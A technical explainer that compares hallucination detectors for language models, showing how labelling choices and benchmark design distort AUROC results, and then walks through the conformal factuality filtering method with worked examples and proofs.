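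## How accurate are these detectors when tested side by side?

To compute an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many decide this by counting the words that an answer shares with a reference. The usual measure is ROUGE-L, which gives a score between 0 and 1 based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. A common rule labels an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this shortcut distorts the results.

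Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". One of the model's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and

ROUGE-L = 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) ≈ 0.29.

The rule labels this correct answer as hallucinated. But if the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model writes "1 October 1997", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the rule accepts the wrong date.

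Janiak and colleagues had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets. They labelled each answer correct or wrong in two ways, with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Three human annotators then marked 200 of Mistral's answers. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong. But the annotators agreed with only 74% of GPT-4o-mini's "wrong" labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers.

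The table gives average AUROCs over the three datasets under each set of labels.

| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, model judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

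Of these four detectors, EigenScore ranks first under word-overlap labels and semantic entropy under the judge's labels. The largest drop was in perplexity's score on Mistral's answers to one dataset, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop, but they divide by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

### Answer length as a detector

Wrong answers in these tests tended to be longer than right ones, so Janiak and colleagues tried using length alone as a score. In a version of the test that gave the models five example answers first, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for EigenScore and 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. The length of a single answer, which takes no extra computation, had an AUROC of 0.67 on Llama and 0.69 on Mistral.

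EigenScore correlates with answer length (0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral), so it may largely be measuring length. This inflates its measured accuracy under word-overlap labels, because a long answer has low precision against a short reference even if it is correct. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the content of Mistral's answers four more times, the AUROC under ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on one dataset.

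Semantic entropy still beat every length score on average for both models, but only by about two points. Length is therefore a useful baseline for whole answers, and a detector that cannot beat it adds little. Length is unlikely to help much with filtering a biography, because the claims are all short and a false birth year is as long as a true one.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same generated answers and labels. It covered 17 datasets and four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as a whole. The table gives AUROCs for eight of the detectors, averaged over the four models. MIND is a classifier that reads hidden states but does not need human labels for training.

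| Detector | What it uses | Questions | Answers from documents | Summaries | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | text | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | text | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | probabilities | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | probabilities | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | probabilities | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
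| EigenScore | internal states | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | internal states | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| MIND | internal states | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Classifiers that read internal states outperformed the other detectors on questions and on answers from supplied documents. They did even better on tool use, where SAPLMA had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. On code, P(True) had the highest average AUROC of all 16 detectors. No detector averaged above 0.66 on summaries.

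No family of detectors performed best in every test, and the best method could differ between models. On multilingual reading questions, a version of SelfCheckGPT performed best on Llama-3.1-8B, a probability-based method called SAR on Llama-3.2-3B, and MIND on both Qwen3 models.

More access to the model did not guarantee better detection either. On Llama-3.2-3B, text-only, probability-based and internal-state methods all averaged about 0.66. Differences within a family of methods were much larger. The internal-state methods ranged from 0.57 for CCS, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates true from false, to 0.75 for MIND.

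SAPLMA's strong results came from tests on the type of question it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained it on 60% of each dataset and tested it on another 20%. It did much worse in the earlier biomedical test when its training data covered only general topics. The benchmark also leaves out detectors that look up sources, so we can't tell from it whether searching the web works better than reading hidden states.

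A second large comparison is much less favourable to most detectors. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 other open models. On HaluBench, a set of answers to questions from several fields, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.915 and their own probe, DRIFT, had 0.911. Methods not trained on labels, including their reimplementation of MIND, were near chance. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

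Yet the "answers from documents" column above, where SAPLMA averaged 0.75, is also based on RAGTruth. Li and colleagues had each model write new responses for GPT-4o-mini to label, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the dataset's expert annotations and a small sample of about 400 responses for training and 100 for testing. Either difference could explain the gap, but neither study shows which one does.

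### Do the rankings hold on small models?

To run a model on a phone or laptop, developers often quantise it, which means storing its parameters at lower precision to save memory. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on two quantised 3-billion-parameter models. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions without access to documents.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
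|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with five samples | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Token-probability margin | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

Semantic entropy came last on Llama and first on Qwen. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80, where −1 would be a complete reversal, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking inverts. However, four detectors can be ordered in only 24 ways, and four of those would give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so a reversal this strong would happen by chance one time in six.

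The AUROCs are also uncertain. Only 12 of Llama's answers and five of Qwen's were labeled correct, so each AUROC depends on how the detector ranked those few answers. For semantic entropy on Llama, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.86. Accuracy of 6% for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen also looks suspiciously low for trivia questions. The answers were labeled by string matching, which may have rejected correct answers written as full sentences.

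On TruthfulQA, a different labelling rule seems to have made the opposite mistake. It marked about 60% of the answers as correct, although Mittal and Mittal say that models of this size normally get fewer than 30% right. Measured against these labels, all four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59. The audit is weak evidence that detector rankings reverse on small models, but it clearly shows that poor labels can make a detector look useless.

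Cherif (2026) also found modest results on small models in *HalluScan*, which tested six detectors on 600 responses from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer worked best, with an AUROC of 0.688. Three methods, including semantic entropy and a language-model judge, tended to give correct responses higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones. A developer who sets a threshold without checking the scores against labelled examples could delete the better answers.

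### Why scores from different benchmarks are not comparable

The AUROC of semantic entropy varies widely between studies, even when they all test it on questions with short answers.

| Study | Models | Source of the labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | six open models | GPT-4 | 0.79 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.76, 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues | four open models | GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 to 0.66 |
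| Bera and colleagues | Mistral-7B | similarity to a reference | 0.60 |
| Mittal and Mittal | two quantised 3B models | string matching | 0.69, 0.89 |

The models, questions, sample counts and labels all differ, so the table cannot show which factor matters most. Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. They compare benchmarks by how the errors arose, which kinds of error the labels distinguish, and what unit of text each label covers.

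Errors can arise naturally when a model does an ordinary task. Researchers can also provoke errors by withholding the text needed to answer a question, as in the dataset PsiloQA, or plant them by editing a correct text or asking a model to write something false. Natural errors are the most like those a user will see, but researchers can't control how many there are or what form they take.

The labels also define errors differently. HaluEval has a single "hallucinated" label, while RAGTruth distinguishes statements that conflict with the source from those that have no basis in it. FaithBench, a set of summaries, separates harmless additions from unwanted ones. Refusals can also affect the score. Janiak and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a hallucination, whereas Li and colleagues left refusals out of the AUROC.

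The same detector output can get different scores depending on the unit of text a benchmark labels. If a detector flags only "1903" in the false sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903", it scores 1 on a benchmark that labels whole sentences. If the benchmark labels characters instead, and an annotator has marked "Chemistry in 1903", the detector has found four of the 17 marked characters. Its precision is 1, its recall is 4/17, and its F1, which combines the two, is about 0.38. Belikova and Rykov give a similar example in which one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels cover characters, words, entities or sentences.

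People also disagree on these boundaries. Belikova and Rykov compared the errors that different annotators had marked in the same English texts. In 22% of the pairs whose markings differed, both annotators had marked the same number of passages, but one had drawn them more narrowly.

### Planted errors are easier to find

The false answers that ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval have features that make them easier to identify. Faujdar and Kadvani found that the false answers to questions and the false dialogue replies tend to share more wording with the source than the faithful ones do. They attribute this to ChatGPT staying close to the topic because its instructions asked for plausible errors. Janiak and colleagues found that the false answers also tend to be longer.

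On HaluEval's questions, treating high ROUGE-L overlap with the source as a sign of hallucination gives an AUROC of 0.82, slightly better than the 0.80 of the entailment model, which checks whether the source supports the answer. The overlap rule would work badly in ordinary use, because it would flag a careful answer that quotes its source and pass an invented answer that ignores it.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu make a related objection to how researchers use HaluEval and three other datasets. They say the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer, so a detector can exploit differences in wording. A score based only on the similarity between the two answers' words reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Computing that score requires the reference answer, which a detector would not have in ordinary use. The result therefore shows that the wording reveals the label, but not that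 every successful detector relied on it.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested a detector trained on labelled examples. Its F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval, but only 66% to 69% on RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+, two datasets of errors that models had made without being told to. TRIVIA+ has 3,224 examples, some with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. On both RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, asking a language model to judge the answer was competitive with more elaborate detectors.

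TRIVIA+ uses questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference, so its errors are not a random sample. This selection was meant to find more hallucinations for the same annotation effort, but it may leave out errors such as a wrong digit in an otherwise matching answer.

### When developers build their own test

BEACON, the detector that combines many signals, had an AUROC of 0.81 on a test that its own developers assembled by pooling seven question sets. Semantic entropy, one of the simpler methods they compared it with, had an AUROC of 0.60.

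The pooling makes this comparison hard to interpret. By their labels, the model hallucinated on 27% of the questions in BoolQ and 85% of those in MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning. A classifier could score well just by recognising which dataset a question came from. Suppose it ignored the answers and gave every question its dataset's hallucination rate as a score. From the sizes and rates that Bera and colleagues list, this would give an AUROC of about 0.78. (The listed sizes add up to 6,017 examples instead of the stated 7,617, so the figure is approximate.)

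BEACON's results on individual datasets were considerably lower than its pooled result, ranging from 0.54 on BoolQ to 0.75 on TruthfulQA. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that BEACON relies on differences between datasets. The simpler methods weren't trained on the pooled data, so they couldn't learn those differences.

DRIFT is a milder case. Its developers designed the comparison in which it was one of the two best detectors, but they reported that SAPLMA, published in 2023, did slightly better on HaluBench. A lead on a developer's own benchmark is weaker evidence than a lead on someone else's, though developers often have good reasons to build a new test, especially if the existing ones are flawed.

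### What an AUROC of 0.8 means for a user

How many errors a detector catches depends on its threshold, and an AUROC of 0.8 doesn't mean that it is right about 80% of claims. Faujdar and Kadvani's entailment model had an AUROC of 0.80 on HaluEval's questions. At the threshold they selected on separate data, it caught 62.5% of the hallucinated answers, and 86.5% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. About half of all the answers were hallucinated, so it must have wrongly flagged about 10% of the faithful ones.

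Suppose a filter with the same error rates processes 100 claims, of which 10 are false:

| | Deleted | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false claims | 6 | 4 |
| 90 true claims | 9 | 81 |

The filter reduces the share of false claims from 10% to 4.7% (4 of 85). Only 40% of the claims it deletes are false, compared with 86.5% of the flagged answers in the original test, because false claims are much rarer here. If only two of the 100 claims were false, the filter would delete about one false claim and ten true ones.

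The result looks worse for whole responses. If the 100 claims come from ten responses with one false claim each, four of those responses still contain an error after filtering. The example is also fairly generous, since most AUROCs in OpenHalDet are below 0.8.

A stricter threshold would catch more errors but delete far more true claims. As a rough model, assume that the scores of true and false claims follow two bell curves with the same spread. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 would then have to delete about 48 of the 90 true claims to catch nine of the ten false ones, and one of the ten responses would still contain an error.

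## How does conformal filtering turn a score into a guarantee?

In the invented five-claim biography, a threshold of 4 removes both errors, but finding that threshold requires checking the claims, which is the work a filter should save. With conformal filtering, the developer checks claims in advance on a calibration set of responses. For each of these responses, the developer finds how strict the filter would have had to be to remove every false claim, then uses the results to set one threshold for all later responses. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method. For a target error rate α, a filtered response contains no false claims with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the new prompts resemble the calibration prompts in a precise sense.

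Conformal filtering is based on a technique called conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For example, a classifier that is unsure about an animal in a photo might return "fox or dog" instead of "fox". This is hard to do with open-ended text, because there are too many possible answers to score, and a set of thousands of biographies would not be useful to someone who asked for one.

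### Why vaguer answers are safer

Mohri and Hashimoto get around this by letting one response stand for a whole set. Let y* be the reference, meaning the text that settles what is true, and write y* ⇒ y if the reference entails the response y. A response is correct if the reference entails it. Its entailment set is

E(y) = {y′ : y′ ⇒ y},

which contains every statement that would make the response true. The response is therefore correct exactly when y* belongs to E(y).

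Their example is the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born, with the reference answer "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". Suppose a model says "Louisville, Kentucky". The entailment set of that answer contains only statements that place his birth in Louisville, which excludes the reference, so the answer is wrong. If the model says only "Kentucky", the set contains statements that place his birth anywhere in the state, including the reference, so the answer is correct. An empty response rules nothing out, so its set contains every possible statement and it always counts as correct.

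Conformal prediction normally enlarges a set of answers until it is likely to contain the truth. Conformal filtering does this by deleting claims from a response until the response is likely to be correct. Each claim rules out some possible truths, so deleting claims makes the response less specific and enlarges the set of possible truths consistent with it. The system never has to list the contents of that set.

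The reference could be a Wikipedia article or everything that a Google search can find, and the judge of entailment could be an expert, a crowd worker or an automatic checker. The guarantee holds for whichever reference and judge the developer chooses. But it covers only what that judge would label as errors, so if the judge accepts a popular misconception, the filter can keep it without breaking the guarantee.

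### The algorithm

The procedure has six steps:

1. The developer collects n prompts like those the system will face, and the model answers them.
2. A language model splits each answer into claims, and a scoring method scores them.
3. Annotators mark each claim as true or false according to the reference.
4. For each response, the developer finds the lowest safe threshold, r. This is the lowest cut-off such that neither it nor any higher cut-off leaves a false claim in the response.
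5. The developer sorts the n values of r and takes the k-th smallest as the cut-off q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean "round up".
6. For each new response, the system deletes every claim that scores below q and joins up the rest.

In the five-claim biography, the highest-scoring false claim is E, with a score of 3, so the lowest safe threshold is one step higher, at 4. A response with no false claims needs no filtering, so its r is 0. Annotators can save time by labeling claims from the highest score down and stopping at the first false one. In the biography, they would label A, B and E and could skip the other two.

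If scores can take any value, there is no "one step higher", so r is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. A rule that keeps every claim scoring at or above q would then keep a false claim that scores exactly q. Mohri and Hashimoto add tiny random noise to the scores so that no two are equal. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) instead keeps only claims that score strictly above the cut-off.

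### An example with nine labelled responses

Suppose a developer labels nine biographies and scores their claims from 0 to 5 by counting supporting resamples, as before. The lowest safe thresholds, in order, are

0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5.

The two biographies with a threshold of 0 contain no errors. The one with a threshold of 5 contains a false claim that four of the five resamples support. For an 80% target, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth-smallest threshold is 4. The table shows the results of applying this and other targets to the new response, the five-claim biography.

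| Target | Value needed | Cut-off | Claims kept | False claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5th | 2 | A, B, D, E | E |
| 70% | 7th | 3 | A, B, E | E |
| 80% | 8th | 4 | A, B | none |
| 90% | 9th | 5 | A | none |
| 95% | 10th | does not exist | nothing | none |

At 70%, the filter keeps the false claim E. The guarantee permits this because it allows up to 30% of responses to contain an error. Raising the target from 80% to 90% removes B, which is true, because the developer doesn't know that this biography is already free of errors at 80%.

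At 95%, the rule sets the cut-off at the tenth-smallest of nine values. By convention, the missing value is infinite, so the filter deletes everything. Nine responses are too few to support a 95% guarantee. Although a cut-off of 5 would have removed every error from all nine calibration responses, there could be a one-in-ten chance that the next response needs a stricter cut-off than any of them. A usable cut-off requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration responses, which is 9 for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

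### Why the bound holds

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same stream of prompts satisfy this assumption, but it can fail if users start asking different kinds of questions.

Let r_new be the lowest safe threshold of the new response. Its value is unknown because the response's claims are unlabelled, but the proof uses only its rank. Suppose first that all n + 1 thresholds are different.

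1. By exchangeability, r_new is equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 thresholds, the largest, or anything in between. Each rank has probability 1/(n + 1).
2. The cut-off q is the k-th smallest calibration threshold. So r_new ≤ q exactly when r_new is among the k smallest of all n + 1 thresholds, which has probability k/(n + 1).
3. Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α.
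4. If r_new ≤ q, then q is safe for the new response, because every cut-off from r_new upwards is safe.

Therefore

P(no false claim remains) ≥ 1 − α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this kind of lower bound also holds when some thresholds are equal, as they are in the nine-response example. The probability is an average over prompts and possible calibration sets, so the error rate for one topic or one calibration set can be higher than α.

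The "+ 1" in the formula for k accounts for the new response. A simpler rule would be to choose the lowest cut-off that leaves errors in at most a share α of the calibration responses. This is slightly too optimistic, because the developer picks the cut-off to suit those very responses. As Angelopoulos and colleagues show, the conformal rule is equivalent to using the simpler rule with a smaller allowance:

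α′ = α − (1 − α)/n.

With nine responses and α = 0.2, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.8/9, or about 0.11, so one of the nine responses may contain an error. With α = 0.05, the allowance is negative, so no cut-off qualifies. With 1,000 responses, the amount subtracted from α is less than a tenth of a percentage point for either value of α.

### How far the filter can overshoot

The theorem also includes an upper bound. Under two further conditions,

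P(no false claim remains) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With nine calibration responses and an 80% target, the true rate would be between 80% and 90%. With 99 responses, it would be between 80% and 81%. The upper bound means the filter can't be much more reliable than the user requested, but it doesn't limit how much text the filter deletes to reach the target.

One condition is that the entailment sets are nested, so raising the cut-off can only make a response less specific. Then any cut-off below r_new leaves an error, and the probability in step 2 equals the probability of success. The other condition is that no two thresholds are equal. Ties can raise the success rate above the upper bound, because every response whose threshold equals the cut-off counts as a success.

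Ties are hard to avoid in practice, because every response without a false claim has the same lowest threshold, and adding noise to the claim scores doesn't separate them. Suppose 78% of a model's responses are correct before filtering and the user asks for 50%. With a reasonably large calibration set, the filter will delete nothing, and 78% will still be correct. The upper bound fails, but this does no harm. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues saw this effect when they re-implemented the method (*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, 2026). On biographies, targets of about 40% or less made no difference, because the unfiltered model already met them.

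### Bad scores delete more

The proof does not depend on the language model or the quality of the scores. A developer could give every claim a random score and the lower bound would still hold, but the cut-off would be much higher because false claims would often score near the top.

In the five-claim biography, random scores would give each of the three true claims a one-in-three chance of scoring above both false ones, so on average only one true claim would survive at the lowest safe threshold. With the resampling scores, two true claims survive, A and B, and with perfect scores all three would. Random scores would do even worse in practice, because the same threshold applies to every response, including those in which a false claim happened to score very high.

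Conformal filtering can use any heuristic claim score, provided that the developer fixes the scoring method before using the calibration set and applies it the same way to new responses. A better detector lets the filter keep more text at the same target, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

### Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on responses from GPT-4, which also split the responses into claims and merged the claims left after filtering. They took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: FActScore (prompts about people), Natural Questions (real queries to Google's search engine) and MATH (mathematics problems, where each solution step counted as a claim).

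The researchers labelled the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier crowd-sourced annotations, and they finished labelling before they ran the experiments. They checked facts with Google and sorted the claims into four classes: factual, subjective, unverifiable and false. Factual and subjective claims counted as correct, and unverifiable and false claims counted as errors. Some of the evidence-based checkers also treat a claim as false when they find no evidence for it.

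The tests compared five ways of scoring claims.

| Score | How it ranks the claims |
|---|---|
| Random | by a random number |
| Ordinal | by position, with earlier claims higher |
| Stated confidence | by GPT-4's own rating from 0 to 1 |
| Frequency | by support in five resampled responses |
| Oracle | by the annotators' labels, with true claims above false ones |

The oracle score can't be computed without the correct answers, so it serves only as an upper limit on what any score could achieve. For frequency scoring, GPT-4 marked each resampled response as supporting the claim (1), contradicting it (−1) or unrelated to it (0). Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.

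To test the bound, they randomly split each set of 50 responses into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the share of error-free test responses closely matched the target, though individual splits varied. This confirms that the procedure works as the theorem predicts, but it does not test the theorem's main assumption, that the calibration and test responses are exchangeable. Random splitting ensures that they are, but in deployment users may ask different kinds of questions from those used for calibration.

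The experiment measures how much text the filter deletes by setting the threshold for each response using the other 49 responses. The table gives approximate results for frequency scoring.

| Dataset | Error-free responses before | Error-free responses after | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% to 30% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 75% to 78% | 90% to 93% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

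Some starting figures are ranges because the published paper gives slightly different numbers in its introduction and its results section. For MATH, the introduction reports a rise from 75% to 95%, but in the results section, deleting a tenth of the claims yields a gain of only about 15 points. Reaching 95% therefore probably required deleting more than a tenth.

Mohri and Hashimoto found reasonable trade-offs with both stated confidence and frequency, and considered frequency particularly promising. The gain on biographies is large, but the sample is only 50 responses. If the true rate were 80%, sampling error alone would have a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points. Repeating the random split 1,000 times does not reduce this uncertainty, because every split reuses the same 50 responses.

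The 80% also includes any responses that the filter emptied, since an empty response contains no false claims. The filter removed every claim from a biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the system returned a message saying that it was uncertain and suggesting a search engine. A biography of the architect Zelma Wilson shrank from five sentences to one, which said only that she was an American architect. Most biographies lost about half their claims at this target, so the filter did more than empty the hard responses and leave the easy ones intact.

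The proportion deleted still varied between responses. To reduce this variation, Mohri and Hashimoto also tried replacing each claim's score with its rank within the response, divided by the number of claims. The fourth-lowest of five claims, for example, would score 0.8. The filter then deletes a similar percentage of every response. The amount deleted became more predictable but slightly larger on average.

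The results come from an old model, but Emmenegger and colleagues tested the filter on a larger scale in 2026. They used Llama-3.3-70B to write the responses, GPT-4o to score the claims and GPT-5.4 to label them, on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. On biographies, the share of error-free responses again met the target at every level. On MATH, the filter often left solutions incomplete when the target was 60% or higher.

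### Allowing a few false claims

A user may be willing to accept a response in which most claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore extend the method to partial factuality, which requires at least a share a of the surviving claims to be true. The only change to the algorithm is in step 4. The lowest safe threshold, r_a, becomes the lowest cut-off such that it and all higher cut-offs leave a share of true claims of at least a. The rest of the proof is the same, and the guarantee becomes

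P(at least a share a of the kept claims is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The two numbers control different things. With a = 0.7 and α = 0.2, at least 80% of responses should have no more than 30% false claims. (The published corollary prints a where α belongs in the formula for the cut-off, but the algorithm in the appendix has it right.)

For the five-claim biography, the shares are as follows:

| Cut-off | Claims kept | Share true |
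|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 60% |
| 2 | A, B, D, E | 75% |
| 3 | A, B, E | 67% |
| 4 | A, B | 100% |
| 5 | A | 100% |

If a = 0.6, every cut-off passes and the biography needs no filtering. If a = 0.7, a cut-off of 2 passes but a cut-off of 3 does not, because it deletes the true claim D and keeps the false claim E. The lowest safe threshold is therefore 4, the same as under the stricter rule. The upper bound no longer applies, because a cut-off below the lowest safe threshold can also pass, as 2 does here.

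Mohri and Hashimoto tested partial factuality with the parameter *a* set to 0.7 for biographies, 0.9 for Natural Questions and 0.8 for MATH. The filter deleted fewer claims than under the full factuality requirement, but they describe the gains as small.

### Joining the claims back together

The algorithm labels and filters separate claims, but readers usually want a paragraph. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that merging changes no claim. Formally, for any claims c₁ to c_m and merging function M,

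y* ⇒ M({c₁, …, c_m}) if and only if y* ⇒ c_i for every i.

The method assumes that the merged text is correct if and only if all its claims are correct. This greatly reduces labelling, because annotators can judge each claim once instead of judging the merged text at every possible cut-off. It also ensures that the entailment sets are nested, which the upper bound requires.

However, a language model does the merging, and it can break the assumption by joining two true claims into one false sentence, as in the earlier Marie Curie example. Mohri and Hashimoto instructed GPT-4 to use only the facts provided, and for Natural Questions and MATH they explicitly prohibited adding information. But they calculated the share of error-free responses from the labels on the separate claims, so their results do not show how often merging introduced an error. Emmenegger and colleagues object that using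 a language model to repair the filtered text brings back the risk of invented claims.

The guarantee can cover the final text without this assumption, but this requires more labelling. For each calibration response, the system merges the highest-scoring claim alone, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. Annotators check each merged text until they find one that is wrong. The threshold then accounts for merging errors, but annotators may have to read as many texts as the response has claims. As a less laborious safeguard, Mohri and Hashimoto also suggest showing the surviving claims alongside the merged text so that users can compare them.

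Even a faithful merge can produce a misleading answer. One MATH problem asked for the sum of all integers that satisfy |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. GPT-4 gave −7 and 7, which sum to 0, but the correct integers are −8 and −7, which sum to −15. The filter deleted the claim that −7 and 7 satisfy both conditions, but the merged text still ended by saying that the sum of −7 and 7 is 0. That is true as arithmetic, but a reader would take it as the answer to the problem.

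## What does each method promise, and under what assumptions?

A conformal filter and a hand-set filter can produce the same text. In the invented five-claim biography, the filter calibrated for 80% kept claims A and B, and a hand-set rule of keeping claims with at least four votes out of five would have kept the same two. The methods differ in what the developer can promise a user about the next biography. The table compares these promises. Its last four rows cover methods related to conformal filtering, which use labelled examples to bound other kinds of error.

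| Promise | What it covers | Labels needed | Main assumptions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking (AUROC) | how often a true claim outscores a false one | true and false claims | new claims resemble the test claims | a few false claims score near the top |
| Calibrated confidence | of claims rated 80%, about 80% are true | claims at every level of confidence | a rating means the same on new claims | many small risks add up in a long response |
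| Measured error rate of a fixed rule | share of filtered responses with a false claim | responses that played no part in choosing the rule | independent draws of similar prompts | the developer tries several rules and reports the best |
| Conformal filtering | chance that a filtered response has a false claim | calibration responses | exchangeability, and a score fixed in advance | an unlucky calibration set, or little text left |
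| Conformal abstention | wrong answers as a share of all questions | questions with reference answers | exchangeability | many errors among the few answers given |
| Set of candidate answers | chance that no answer in the set is acceptable | prompts with a test of acceptability | independent draws | the reader can't tell which answer is the good one |
| Limit on false alarms | share of correct answers flagged | correct answers only | new correct answers resemble the old ones | the detector misses many hallucinations |
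| Limit on the share of false claims | average share of kept claims that are false | claims in calibration responses | independent draws, and a correction for trying many thresholds | the correction makes the bound loose |

Calibrated confidence scores can come close to giving a guarantee about a whole response. If three claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 of being true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03, or 6%, even if the errors are correlated. A system could keep claims, starting with those with the highest scores, as long as this total stayed within the allowed error rate α. But scores that are accurate on average over all claims can still be too high for the claims in a particular response, which would make the total too low.

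### The same order with a different stopping point

Two filters that use the same score delete claims in the same order. In the biography, C goes first with one vote, followed by D, E, B and A. The developer may set the cut-off by instinct, after reading some outputs, or by conformal calibration, but the cut-off only determines how far down that list the filter goes. Calibration therefore does not improve the ranking.

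Both filters therefore have an AUROC of 5/6, and a conformal filter is no better at detecting hallucinations than a heuristic one that uses the same score. Each threshold gives an error rate and a level of retention, and calibration picks one of these combinations. A developer who guessed the same threshold would get the same results, but would not know what error rate to expect.

### A fixed rule can have a bound too

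A hand-set threshold can also come with a guarantee. Suppose a developer chooses the rule "keep claims with at least three votes out of five" before seeing any labels. The lowest safe thresholds for the nine labelled biographies in the conformal example were 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, so this rule leaves seven of the nine free of false claims.

That is 78%, but nine biographies are a small sample. An exact binomial bound asks how low the true success rate p could be before a result this good became unlikely. For a one-sided 95% bound, the developer solves

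P(at least 7 of 9 clean) = 36p⁷(1 − p)² + 9p⁸(1 − p) + p⁹ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.45. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the rule leaves at least 45% of such biographies free of false claims. With 70 clean biographies out of 90, the same calculation would give about 69%.

This bound holds only if the test prompts are drawn independently from the prompts that the system will face, and the developer chose the rule without looking at the labels. If the developer tries all five cut-offs and reports the best one, the bound no longer holds, because that cut-off may have done best by luck. A simple correction divides the 5% allowance for error by the number of rules tried. With five rules, seven clean biographies out of nine would support a bound of only 34%.

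Hand labelling limits the size of such tests, so developers often let a language model judge the responses. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a test of whether a model's error rate is below a chosen limit, using many judge labels and a smaller set of true labels. The smaller set provides estimates of how often the judge flags faulty responses and how often it flags good ones. If a judge flags 90% of faulty responses and 10% of good ones, and flags 26% overall, then the true error rate R satisfies

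0.9R + 0.1(1 − R) = 0.26,

so R is 20%. The test also has to allow for uncertainty in the two estimates, which can be large if the set of true labels is small.

### One calibration set may be unlucky

The 45% for the fixed rule and the 80% for conformal filtering are different kinds of guarantee. The binomial method gives a valid bound for at least 95% of the samples a developer might draw. The conformal figure is an average over new responses and possible calibration sets, but a developer normally draws one calibration set and uses its threshold for every user.

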